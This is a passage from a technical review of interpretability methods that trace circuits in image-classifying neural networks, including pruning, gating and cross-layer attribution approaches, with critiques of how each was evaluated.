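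The table gives the sums for heads and, in brackets, the averages per image.

| Body part and layer | FLOWIN | Most active units |
|---|---|---|
| Bird heads, layer 5 | 10.837 (0.22) | 5.478 (0.11) |
| Bird heads, layer 4 | 8.042 (0.16) | 0.647 (0.01) |
| Bird heads, layer 3 | 3.835 (0.08) | 0.873 (0.02) |
| Cat heads, layer 5 | 17.251 (0.35) | 13.215 (0.26) |

FLOWIN scored best for every body part of every animal in all three layers. Still, an average overlap of 0.22 is low. If the active region and the head were the same size, only about 36% of each would lie inside the other.

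The most active units are also a weak baseline. FLOWIN starts with a map that is bright on the animal and selects similar maps in lower layers, so its units should overlap with the animal's body almost automatically. The most active units in a layer may be responding to grass or sky. Units ranked by activation times gradient would have been a stronger baseline, because that measure also depends on the class.

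The larger gap is that overlap with a head does not show that a unit helped produce the label "bird". Cui and colleagues report no ablation test of whether the flow is necessary or sufficient. They derived the starting weights by switching units off, but relied on matching maps for everything below the last convolutional layer.

### Two maps that look alike

Matching maps can select the wrong lower unit. Suppose an upper unit b copies a lower unit a₁, so that b = a₁ on every image. Another lower unit, a₂, has no weight connecting it to b, but on this photograph its map is exactly twice that of a₁. FLOWIN can rebuild b perfectly from a₁ with a weight of 1 or from a₂ with a weight of 0.5. The second fit has half the l1 penalty, so FLOWIN selects a₂ and leaves out a₁, the unit b depends on. The two fits would tie under the original count of nonzero weights.

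Two units are unlikely to have identical maps, but small maps are often very similar. Each position in a 7 × 7 map covers a 32 × 32 pixel block of the photograph, and a small bird's beak and eye easily fit into one block, so after shrinking, a beak unit and an eye unit can have nearly the same map.

Dividing each map by its overall magnitude before the fit would remove a₂'s advantage, but it would also make a₁ and a₂ identical, so the fit could not distinguish between them. Cui and colleagues do not describe any such step. The body-part test cannot detect the mistake, because a₂ is active in the same places as a₁ and overlaps with the head just as well.

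FLOWIN can also miss real links. The car unit that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view, so the wheel map peaks below the peak of the car map. The kernels span this distance, but FLOWIN compares the maps position by position and finds a poor match.

The same researchers avoided the problem with a₂ in *CHAIN* (Wang, Cui and Wang, 2020), where they again used random gates, but to link one layer to another. They switched off random sets of lower units, recorded how the average activation above changed, and fitted a sparse weighted sum to the results. In the example, closing the gate of a₁ brings b to zero, while closing the gate of a₂ has no effect, so over many trials the fit gives its weight to a₁.

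CHAIN averages each map over all positions, so an offset between wheels and car does no harm either. But it needs many forward passes for each image. Ablation is also more likely to put the network into unfamiliar states when many units are off at once, although CHAIN, like CHIP, gives such trials less influence.

Each node in CHAIN is a concept, represented by a weighted combination of units fitted to labelled images. For a photograph that a ResNet-18 network classified as "pasture", the graph linked the scene to a house, grass, a fence and a horse, then the horse to a torso, the torso to skin, and skin to the colour orange. Wang, Cui and Wang decided in advance to look for objects in one layer, parts in the layer below, then materials, then colours, so this order is not a finding about the network.

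### Removing units until the prediction is about to change

The second approach treats the choice of units as a compression problem, in which the aim is to find the smallest part of the network that gives the same answer for an image. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached a gate to every unit in every convolutional layer. Their gates work like volume controls. Each one multiplies the unit's feature map by a number gᵢ, which starts at 1 and can be anything from 0 to 10. For a single image, they adjusted all the gates together to minimise

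−Σ_c p_c log q_c + γ Σᵢ gᵢ

Here p_c is the probability that the intact network assigns to class c, and q_c is the probability with the gates in place. The first term, called the cross-entropy, grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The second is again an l1 penalty, which pushes gates towards zero. Neither term uses the correct label, so the method explains a wrong prediction the same way as a right one.

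They ran 30 rounds of adjustment per image with γ = 0.05 and kept the round with the lowest total among those where the top prediction still matched the original. The units whose gates remained above zero form the image's critical path. As in FLOWIN, the method assigns numbers only to individual units, not to pairs of units.

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the paths contained on average 13.51% of VGG16's units, or roughly 570 of 4,224. By design, the paths gave the same top prediction as the intact network. Their top five predictions included the correct class for 88.54% of images, compared with 89.99% for the intact network.

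Wang and colleagues also tried removing units in order of activation size, 2% at a time, and stopped as soon as the prediction changed. This left 88.77% of the units. Removing the smallest weights first left 89.23%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because only the gates can compensate for removed units, by taking values above 1 that amplify the remaining ones.

Unlike Cui and colleagues, they tested whether the critical path was necessary, by switching off only its units in the intact network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Switching off the top 1% of the path, which is five or six units per image, reduced accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off the whole path brought accuracy close to zero. The first result is more impressive, because losing 570 units that are active on an image would probably ruin the prediction however they were chosen. A comparison with equally many strongly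 active units would have shown how special the path is.

The gates also carry information about the image. When Wang and colleagues grouped photographs of tench by the similarity of their gates, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed squatting anglers holding it. Crowdsourced workers compared such groupings with ones based on activations in the last pooling layer. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of cases and the activation-based groups more consistent in 22%.

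Another use was to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The gates for an altered image resembled those for the original in the lower layers, but came to resemble those for the attacker's target class in the higher layers. A classifier trained on the gates from one image per class and its altered version separated genuine from altered images with a score of up to 0.905, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

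### Units that wake up

A pruned network can give the right answer using units that the intact network did not use. In the earlier example, the unit b = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ − 3a₃ − 1) outputs 0 when a₃ = 1, but its output rises to 2.2 if pruning removes a₃. The pruned network may then use b to reach the same label, and b will appear in a graph meant to explain the original decision.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues built a pruning algorithm that deliberately causes this. It repeatedly scores all units by the absolute value of activation times gradient and removes the one with the lowest nonzero score. Inactive units therefore stay in the network while active ones are removed, and some of the inactive units become active.

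The algorithm was run on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units were left. About 69% of the remaining units had been silent in the intact network. This shows that a small subnetwork can preserve the response without containing the units that produced it. Because the algorithm is designed to find bad solutions, the result does not show that ordinary pruning goes this badly wrong.

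The critical paths of Wang and colleagues did much better, with about 8% of formerly silent units. But this depended on setting every gate to 1 at the start, which Wang and colleagues had done without discussing it. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the originally active units less closely. They also took a photograph of figs, kept only 2% of the units, and generated images that strongly activate the remaining subnetwork. The images looked like noise when the gates had started at random values, but were still related to the photograph when the gates had started at 1.

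They instead propose ranking units by their contribution in the intact network, without pruning. They score contribution using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients with 50 steps. Both methods give a silent unit a score of zero, so it can't enter the path. The completeness of integrated gradients also makes scores comparable across layers, so units from the whole network can go into one ranking. The images generated for the figs showed little except figs.

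They also turned the paths into heat maps of the photograph and tested those. In one test, they deleted the pixels that a heat map marked as important, trained a new network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the deleted pixels were the useful ones. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the accuracy was 0.099 for heat maps from integrated gradients on units, 0.242 for integrated gradients applied directly to pixels, and 0.096 for Grad-CAM.

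This is good evidence that the units respond to relevant parts of the image, but weaker evidence that the path is enough to produce the prediction, because Khakzar and colleagues froze the other units at their original values instead of removing them when they computed the heat maps.

Ranking by contribution overlooks inactive units, as gradients usually do. In the example, a₃ gets no credit for keeping b inactive, even if that is why the network did not choose another class. Pruning removes a₃ without accounting for b becoming active as a result.

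### A subnetwork for a whole class

Pruning can also produce one subnetwork per class. In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hu, Cao and colleagues gave every unit a gate between 0 and 1 for each class and adjusted the gates on images of that class. Their objective rewarded correct predictions and, in each layer, penalised both the amount of activation passing through the gates and the difference between the gated and original maps. The first penalty pushed gates towards 0, and the second pushed them towards 1. After 20 rounds, they set gates above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

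Hu and colleagues tested each subnetwork only on images of its own class, so their accuracy figures do not show that a subnetwork can recognise anything. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 99.9% for VGG16 and from 76.1% to 99.9% for ResNet50, a network with skip connections. But a subnetwork that answers "goldfish" to every image also scores 100% on goldfish, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their subnetworks can output their class whatever the image shows. A proper sufficiency test would include images of other classes and check that the goldfish subnetwork rejects them.

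They tested whether the subnetworks were selective in a different way. They joined four photographs from different classes into one image, fed it to the subnetwork for one of the classes, and checked whether the strongest activations fell on the matching photograph, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time. In VGG16, the share of hits started to rise at the eighth of the thirteen convolutional layers and was highest in the last two. The subnetworks therefore respond selectively in the upper layers, even though their final output is not informative.

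Hu and colleagues also compared subnetworks to explain mistakes. When VGG16 misclassified an ImageNet photograph, such as a miniature poodle that it labelled a toy poodle, the subnetworks for the correct and the mistaken class shared 78.59% of their units on average, against 73.74% for the correct class and all other classes. This small difference does not show that the shared units caused the mistakes, and it may only reflect the network's use of similar units to recognize similar-looking animals.

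### Preserving the response of one unit

The graph can also end at a single unit inside the network instead of a class. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, picked such a unit and looked for the smallest circuit that still produces its responses. They removed kernels instead of units, so their method selects individual edges, unlike FLOWIN and the critical paths method.

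Formally, they wanted to keep at most κ kernels, without retraining, and minimise the total change in the unit's response over a set of images:

Σₙ |f(all kernels; image n) − f(kept kernels; image n)|

There are too many combinations of kernels to try, so they scored each kernel and kept those with the highest scores. They compared three scores, all based on gradients. ActGrad averages the absolute value of activation times gradient over the positions of the map that a kernel contributes to the upper unit. SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights and their gradients. FORCE repeats SNIP several times and removes some kernels after each round, because a kernel's importance can change once others are gone.

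Hamblin and colleagues ran the test on four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18), plus an AlexNet whose training had pushed many kernels towards zero. In each network, they chose 60 units from the third convolutional layer upwards, recorded each unit's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning, and calculated the correlation between the two. The three scores did about equally well, and all did better than weight size. This agrees with the poor results that Rajaram and colleagues got from weight size.

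They then used ActGrad on all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version with sparse training, every unit's responses had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals when half of the relevant kernels were left. With fewer than 20% left, some units lost their original pattern of responses, while others kept it with only 0.1% of the kernels.

One of the smallest circuits belongs to unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it, 13 were enough to give highly correlated responses, so a single diagram can show them all. An image generated to activate the unit in the intact network looks complicated, but the thickest edges in the diagram suggest that the unit detects something much simpler, a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its field of view.

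A high correlation is a lenient standard, though. If the pruned circuit halves the unit's response to every image, the correlation is still 1, but the next layer would receive quite different input. Hamblin and colleagues used the absolute value of the correlation, so even a circuit that reverses all the responses would score perfectly. The circuit preserves which images the unit tells apart, but not necessarily the values it passes on.

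The scores depend on the images, so researchers can use the same method to look for the circuit behind a subset of a unit's responses. One polysemantic unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. These might share a pattern that people overlook, or the network might detect them separately. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once for the terriers and once for the cylinders. As the circuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers.

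As a control, they mixed terriers and cylinders at random into two sets and pruned for each set. This time the two circuits largely overlapped, so the difference between the first two circuits came from the categories and not from pruning on separate sets of images. This is good evidence that the network detects terriers and cylinders separately.

They found a similar division in a unit that detects circles. They showed it quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to preserve the unit's response to one arc. The resulting circuit still responded to larger and smaller arcs with the same orientation, but not to arcs with other orientations. A circuit for a second orientation shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first.

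Right-angled corners lowered the unit's response below zero, and pruning for that effect revealed further circuits that inhibit the unit when a corner is present. Hamblin and colleagues could trace this inhibition because they measured the unit's value before ReLU. After ReLU, the value would have been zero for every corner, with no gradient, and the graph would have lacked the kernels that distinguish a circle from a square.

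## Can a concept shown in a few images be traced through the network?

Pruning requires an output to preserve, either a class or a unit that researchers have already picked. Researchers studying how a network detects cars may have neither, because ImageNet has classes for cabs, minivans and pickups but none for cars in general, and they may not yet know which units respond to cars. They can, however, easily collect photographs of cars.

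Rajaram and colleagues' method, Cross-Layer Attribution, starts from a few images that show the same concept. They presented it at a workshop in 2023 and published a longer preprint in 2024. The method selects a fixed number of units, k, in each of several neighbouring layers, so that the selected units are strongly linked to each other on those images. Because it doesn't use the logits, it can trace a concept that has no class, such as text written on an object.

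### From link scores to a circuit

To score each link, Rajaram and colleagues multiply the lower unit's absolute activation by the gradient of the upper feature map's size. They average the scores over the example images and put the averages in an attribution matrix, with one row per lower unit and one column per upper unit. Each pair of neighbouring layers has its own matrix, which doesn't depend on k.

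The algorithm starts in the lowest chosen layer, where it adds up each row and keeps the k units with the highest totals. It then moves up, and in each layer keeps the k units with the highest total score from the units it selected in the previous layer.

These first choices can be poor, because a row total includes links to units that end up outside the circuit. The algorithm therefore sweeps back down, keeping the k units in each layer whose links to the selected units above have the highest total score. It then alternates upward and downward sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

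The table shows an invented matrix for photographs of bird heads. The rows are lower units and the columns are upper units.

| | Beak | Eye | Leaf | Bark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Curve | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Texture | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

With k = 2, the algorithm first selects texture and corner. They give beak a score of 10, eye 5, leaf 4 and bark 4, so it selects beak and eye. The downward sweep counts only those two columns, which gives corner 9, curve 9 and texture 6. Curve replaces texture, whose links were spread evenly over all four upper units. In the next upward sweep, beak scores 10 and eye 8, so both stay. Another pair of sweeps changes nothing, and the algorithm stops. The four links inside the circuit now total 18, up from 15 before the downward sweep.

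The algorithm doesn't always find the best circuit. If the texture row were 2, 2, 5 and 3, its total would still be 12, but texture and corner would now lead to beak and leaf. The downward sweep would give corner 8, texture 7 and curve 4. The algorithm would then stop with a total of 15, although corner, curve, beak and eye would still give 18.

With two layers, a sweep never lowers the total, so the selection eventually stops changing. With three or more, the algorithm chooses a middle layer to suit the layer above on the way down and the layer below on the way up. For some matrices it would alternate between two circuits forever, so a program needs a limit on the number of sweeps.

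Links that inhibit the upper unit have negative scores, so units that mainly inhibit others rank near the bottom and are unlikely to enter the circuit. The score also doesn't compare the example images with images that lack the concept, so if every car photograph shows a road, units that respond to tarmac can enter the car circuit.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use pairs of images to control for the background. They study vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits an image into patches and passes information between them. For each photograph, they make a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the gap. They then test each link in the network by replacing its value for the original photograph with its value for the copy. A road in the background is the same in both images, so replacing the value of a link that carries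 only information about the road makes little difference.

### The car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues first tested their method on the car circuit in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues had read by hand from the weights. They used 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and selected five units in each of three layers. These 15 units included all four from the original circuit, the car unit and the three that feed it. Rajaram and colleagues describe the other 11 as selective for car features too.

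This agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different information. But the known circuit has only four units, and matching it can only show that the method finds known units. The evidence for the other 11 is the images that activate them most. Choosing the units most active on car photographs might also have found the original four, but Rajaram and colleagues don't report that comparison.

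They tested what the circuit does by running the network on images of sports cars, replacing the activations along every path in the circuit with those from a photograph of a banana, and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. The change was larger than when they replaced the activations of units chosen at random, by weight size, or by contribution to the logits of the car classes.

Cross-Layer Attribution beat selection by logits, which is surprising because it doesn't use logits. The test may partly explain this, since it interferes only with what passes between the selected units, and Cross-Layer Attribution selects units for their links to each other.

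### CatFish

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct circuit for a concept. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built CatFish, a dataset whose classes are pairs of known concepts. They took ten ImageNet classes: tabby cat, tench, sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, petri dish, pyjamas, loafer, joystick and guillotine. They made 20 of the 45 possible pairs into new classes, such as "tabby-pajama". For each image, they shrank one photograph of each concept in the pair to 100 by 100 pixels and placed the two without overlap on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels.

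Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned an InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images. Every concept appears in at least two classes, so recognising one of the two objects is never enough to determine the label. For example, a tabby appears with a petri dish in one class, and with pyjamas, a joystick or a hotpot in three others.

To find the circuit for a concept, researchers ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 images that each showed the concept twice, such as two tabbies. They looked at the last three layers and tried many values of k, the number of units chosen per layer. For comparison, they also chose k units per layer at random, by activation, or by weight size.

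They then removed each circuit by edge pruning, which works as follows:

1. Run the image through the intact network and save the activations in the circuit's first two layers.
2. Set the circuit's units in the first of these layers to zero and compute the second layer again.
3. Give every unit in the second layer that is outside the circuit its saved activation back.
4. Compute the rest of the network from there.

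Suppose the circuit contains a₂ and b from the earlier example, where zeroing a₂ lowers b from 2.2 to 0. Another unit, c, also depends on a₂ but is outside the circuit. Ordinary ablation of a₂ changes both b and c. Edge pruning also sets b to 0 but restores c to its original value. With k = 5, edge pruning cuts the 25 links between five lower and five upper units.

Edge pruning leaves the links between the circuit's second and third layers intact. The third-layer units can influence which units the algorithm selects below them but are not used in the test, so once the first two layers are fixed, any five third-layer units would give the same accuracy.

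Cutting links chosen at random or by weight barely affected accuracy. Cutting the links between the most active units lowered accuracy on the classes that contain the concept, and cutting those selected with Cross-Layer Attribution lowered it much further. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, since a network that no longer detects tabbies can't mistake an image of pyjamas and a loafer for "tabby-pajama".

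The wrong answers are more informative than the drop in accuracy, which general damage could also cause. After losing the sports-car circuit, the network assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the loafer classes when given images of a sports car and a loafer. It apparently still recognised the loafer but not the sports car. Because there are five loafer classes, the network would still guess correctly about one time in five even if the concept were completely removed.

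Removing larger tabby circuits eliminated the concept more completely, and the probability of the correct class fell gradually as k increased. This suggests that the network uses more units to detect tabbies than the smallest circuits contain.

The comparison with the most active units has the same weakness as the car test. The most active units in two layers may be only weakly linked, so cutting the links between them could do little even if the units matter. Setting all the selected units to zero, without restoring anything, would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the two methods selected quite different units, and Rajaram and colleagues take this as a sign that many strongly active units have little effect on the output.

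Rajaram and colleagues also ran the method on images of whole classes. The "tabby-pajama" circuit, with 2k units per layer, overlapped strongly with the combined tabby and pyjama circuits, which had k units per layer each. The circuits for "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" shared five units, all of which responded to tabbies. They conclude that the network builds its classes by combining concept circuits. That is plausible, but a large overlap is to be expected however the network combines the objects later, because an image with a tabby and pyjamas activates units for both.

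### Removing text from CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, also responds to words inside an image. It may classify an apple with the label "iPod" stuck to it as an iPod. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether removing the part of the network that responds to text in images would prevent such mistakes. The task was to tell red traffic lights from green ones when overlaid text named the wrong colour.

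To separate text from real traffic lights, they wrote "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" on ordinary photographs in various fonts, colours and positions. They needed only 50 images to find the text circuit. They then removed it by circuit pruning, which sets the circuit's units to zero in all its layers and keeps the other units in those layers at their original activations.

The experiments covered three layers of CLIP and several circuit sizes. Removing 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised accuracy on images with misleading text from 3% to 87%. There were only two possible answers, so a network that could use neither the text nor the light would have scored about 50%, which means CLIP must still have been using the colour of the light.

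The result is less convincing as a test of the circuit's links. In a chain of layers, circuit pruning has the same effect as zeroing only the circuit's units in its last layer. Every other unit in that layer gets its original activation back, so changes in lower layers don't affect the output. The experiment shows that some units carry the text, but not that the method found the route by which the text reached them.

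Rajaram and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary images after the removal, or a comparison with removing the same number of random units. They also don't mention using separate images to choose the layer and circuit size, so 87% may be somewhat optimistic.

Later work filled some of these gaps for vision transformers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) removed attention heads, which move information between image patches. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to overlaid words, and removed heads only while the loss of accuracy on clean images stayed below one percentage point. In the smallest of five CLIP models, removing 8 of 144 heads raised accuracy on images with misleading text from 46.94% to 66.84% in a 100-class task.

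Hufe and colleagues found that the models could still recognise words after the heads were removed, although their scores on two word-recognition tests fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. In all five models, a simpler defence that detects text in the image and blurs it gave higher accuracy than removing the heads. However, it has to run on every image, while the heads need to be removed only once.

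Żukowska and colleagues traced the text through individual links and suppressed the activations associated with it. The share of images that CLIP assigned to the class named in large overlaid text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Together, these results are good evidence that CLIP's response to text can be largely separated from its recognition of objects. But they come from other methods and a different kind of network, so they provide little evidence about whether Cross-Layer Attribution selects the right units.

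### From planted concepts to natural ones

The CatFish labels require the network to recognise two known concepts, a tabby and its partner, but the network might do so in many different ways, so we don't know which units detect them. The experiment can show that removing a circuit removes the right concept, but not whether the circuit contains all the units involved and no others.

The concepts are also unusually easy to separate. InceptionV1 had learned all ten as ImageNet classes before the fine-tuning. In CatFish, they appear in separate squares and with several different partners, so a unit for pyjamas doesn't help recognise a tabby. A natural concept such as "beak" is harder to separate, because almost every photograph of a beak also shows an eye and feathers. Units for all three will be active on the example images, and the scores don't show which one the researcher meant.

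Even in CatFish, a concept includes whatever usually surrounds the object. Each square contains a whole ImageNet photograph, shrunk to fit, so a photograph of a tench may also show the angler's hands. If the network uses hands to recognise tench, removing the hand unit lowers accuracy on the tench classes, and this counts as a success in the experiment.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests Cross-Layer Attribution on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers implemented it from its published pseudocode and compared it with their own method, which weights each link by its effect on the class logit. They applied both methods to three vision transformers. Each node was a direction in activation space, learned by a separate network, rather than a single unit.

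In a sufficiency test, averaged over many circuit sizes, Cross-Layer Attribution preserved 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7% of the class score in the three models, compared with 94.1%, 85.1% and 82.3% for the paper's own method. Random circuits preserved between 27.0% and 30.2%. A second test measured how much ablating the selected nodes in one layer weakened the selected nodes in later layers. Cross-Layer Attribution did as well as the paper's method or slightly better, with reductions of about 55% to 57%.

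So the method finds nodes that depend on each other, as intended. But a circuit of such nodes can still account for little of the prediction, because the network may use a concept only slightly to choose the label. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to explain why a photograph got its label. It matters less for the text circuit in CLIP, where the aim was to find a particular ability whether or not it determined most answers.

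### The effect of fixing k

The algorithm allows a different k for each layer, but the researcher has to choose each value in advance. Rajaram and colleagues call this restriction on the circuit's shape the method's main limitation. With k = 5, the car circuit has five units in every layer, whether the layer contains three units for cars or thirty. If there are three, the algorithm fills the other two places with the next best units, and only thinner edges mark them as weaker choices. The circuit also includes every link between its selected units in neighbouring layers, however low the link's score.

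Anani and colleagues measured how a circuit's size affects its accuracy. In a ResNet-101, they kept the same fraction of the highest-scoring units in each layer, set the rest to zero and tested the circuit on images of its own class. Small circuits did badly because they lacked units needed to recognize the class. Accuracy peaked at 83% with 70% of the units, above the intact network's 78%, and then fell as the circuit grew to include units that support other classes. This test has the same limitation as the one by Hu and colleagues.

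Rajaram and colleagues checked whether their circuits depend on k by computing them from scratch at a series of values. They compared each circuit with the next larger one, for example k = 50 with k = 55, and divided the number of units the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The result was never below 0.85. It would be 0.91 if all 50 units reappeared among the 55, so the circuits mostly grow by adding units to those already selected. They were less stable at very low values of k, which give graphs small enough to read. The check also doesn't show whether 5 or 50 is the better size.

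The rule for choosing the units seems to matter less than their number. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared keeping a fixed number of nodes per layer, a fixed percentage, or enough nodes for their combined importance to pass a threshold. In the sufficiency test, the remaining class score differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the rules in each model. These figures, too, are averages over many circuit sizes, so they can't be used to choose a size.

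A suitable k also depends on how many concepts the example images share. The car photographs share wheels, windows and roads, and the algorithm puts the units for all three into one circuit. *Granular Concept Circuits* instead builds several circuits and uses thresholds rather than a fixed k.

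## Can each concept in an image be given its own graph?

Kwon, Lee and Choi developed *Granular Concept Circuits* to separate the concepts in an image. The method builds many small circuits per image, each of which starts at one strongly active unit and runs forward through the layers. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard. The researchers looked at the images that most activate the units and described three of the circuits as the sky, flags and clock in the photograph.

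### Choosing the roots

Kwon and colleagues call the starting units roots. A unit is a root if the photograph is among the 1% of images in the dataset that activate it most, which would be the top 500 in a dataset of 50,000.

This rule favours units that respond to rare things. Suppose 6% of the images show birds and a unit responds to all of them. That unit can be a root for at most one in six of those images. A unit for something rarer, such as a red beak, can be a root for every image that shows one. The bird unit may still enter a circuit later if a root leads to it.

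The outputs of ResNet50's 16 convolutional blocks have 15,104 units in total. Each unit is a root for the images in its top 1%, so an average image should have about 151 roots. The published examples have 11, 17 and 20 circuits, so many roots presumably link to nothing or belong to another root's circuit.

Researchers can loosen the rule to the top 10%, which gives more circuits and a wider range of concepts. But roots that are less active on the photograph may lead to circuits that are less relevant to it.

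### Two scores for a link

Starting from a root, the method searches the next layer for units that depend on the root in this photograph and also respond to similar images in general. It scores each condition separately.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures dependence. The method zeroes the source unit, takes the drop in each unit of the next layer, replaces negative drops with zero and divides by the total:

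sensitivityⱼ = max(0, dropⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, dropₖ)

The Semantic Flow Score compares the images that activate the two units most. It is the share of the source unit's top images that are also among the target's:

flowⱼ = |top images of source ∩ top images of j| / |top images of source|

If 4 of a source unit's 10 top images are also among the target's, the score is 0.4. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate four links from a unit that responds to fluffy textures.

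| Target unit | Drop | Sensitivity | Shared top images | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolly coat | 3 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Lampshade | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| Smooth metal | −2 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

With cut-offs of 0.2 for sensitivity and 0.175 for semantic flow, the method keeps only the link to the woolly coat. It drops the link to the lampshade unit, which depends on the fluffy unit but shares none of its top images. Kwon and colleagues introduced the Semantic Flow Score to remove such links, which they regard as spurious. In a similar example on their project page, the method keeps a link that continues the concept "fluffy hair" and discards another with high sensitivity but low semantic flow.

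### From links to a circuit

The cut-off for semantic flow is the average score of all units in the target layer, which is 0.175 in the table. This cut-off can be very lenient in a real layer. If the source shares no top images with most of the 2,048 units above it, the average is close to zero, and a single shared image is enough to pass. Kwon and colleagues chose the average because a stricter cut-off could remove valid links in networks with many polysemantic units.

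For sensitivity, they use peaks-over-threshold, a statistical method for finding extreme values. It starts with a provisional cut-off, such as the 95th percentile, which leaves about 102 of 2,048 units. It then fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which their scores exceed that level. According to this curve, the share of them that exceed it by more than y is

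(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the share falls. With σ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, for example, a quarter of the 102 scores should lie more than 0.02 above the provisional level. The fitted curve therefore provides a way to place the final cut-off that adapts to each set of scores, so researchers don't have to choose it by hand.

The units that pass both cut-offs join the circuit, and each becomes a new source. The process stops when no source has further links that pass. The sensitivity scores are the edge weights.

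Each step compares a unit only with its immediate source, so the concept can change from one step to the next. In a vision transformer, a circuit for a photograph of a cauliflower went from round patterns in a ball, a flower and a hot-air balloon to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. In ResNet50, a peacock circuit went from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

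Circuits can also merge. The links out of a unit depend on the photograph but not on the root, so the program can save and reuse them. If the circuits for the flags and the clock reach the same unit, they are identical from there on. The method can therefore give two concepts different units in the lower layers but the same units near the output.

In ResNet50, the "next layer" is the next block, which contains three convolutional layers and a skip connection. Within each group of blocks, the skip connection adds a unit's feature map directly to that of the unit with the same number in the next block. Zeroing the source unit removes this contribution even if the convolutional layers don't use the source's feature map. The two units also tend to share top images, so their link can easily pass both cut-offs. One published circuit contains unit 861 in four successive blocks. Such links may show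 only that the network carries a feature forward without combining it with anything. VGG19 has no skip connections, so its circuits don't have this problem.

### Zeroing the circuits

To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set all the units in an image's circuits to zero and measured the logit. They compared this with zeroing the same number of units chosen at random or from outside the circuits. The table gives the average logits for 100 randomly selected ImageNet images.

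| | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 | 18.23 |
| Random units zeroed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 | 15.88 |
| Circuit units zeroed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 | 9.62 |
| Units outside zeroed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 | 16.63 |

On average, zeroing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.61, compared with 2.35 for random units and 1.60 for units outside the circuits. The paper's text gives these drops as percentages, but they are differences in logits. The text also gives a drop of 8.67 for the ResNets, whereas the table's figures give 11.02. It gives the drop for units outside the circuits as 1.74.

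The effect is large in both ResNets but much smaller in MobileNetV3, where zeroing the circuits lowered the logit by 4.39 and zeroing random units lowered it by 2.33. A lower logit may not change the predicted label, since the logits of other classes may fall too. For three transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Zeroing the circuits reduced it from 73.57% to 39.72% on average, and zeroing random units reduced it to 72.76%.

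These results are good evidence that the selected units matter, but weaker evidence about the links. Every root is unusually active on the photograph, while many random units may output almost nothing, so zeroing those random units would have little effect. A fairer comparison would zero the roots alone, or an equal number of other strongly active units.

A test of different cut-offs makes this gap more important. Zeroing the circuits in ResNet50 left a logit of 6.41 with the provisional cut-off at the 95th percentile, and 6.60 at the 90th, which admits more units. The two tests probably used different images, because the intact network's logit also changed, from 17.17 to 16.77. Kwon and colleagues had expected looser cut-offs to cause larger drops, and suggest that only a small part of the network is engaged for a given image. It is also possible that the roots cause most of the drop, since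 they don't depend on the cut-off.

Kwon and colleagues tested only whether the circuits are necessary, though they conclude that the circuits are both faithful (able to do the task alone) and complete. They zeroed a limited number of units outside the circuits, which does not show that the circuits would work without all the others.

The ablation also doesn't test the method's main claim, that each concept in an image has its own circuit, because it removes all of the image's circuits at once. Researchers could test this by zeroing only the clock's circuit and checking whether the network stops responding to clocks but still responds to flags.

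### Testing the links and asking people

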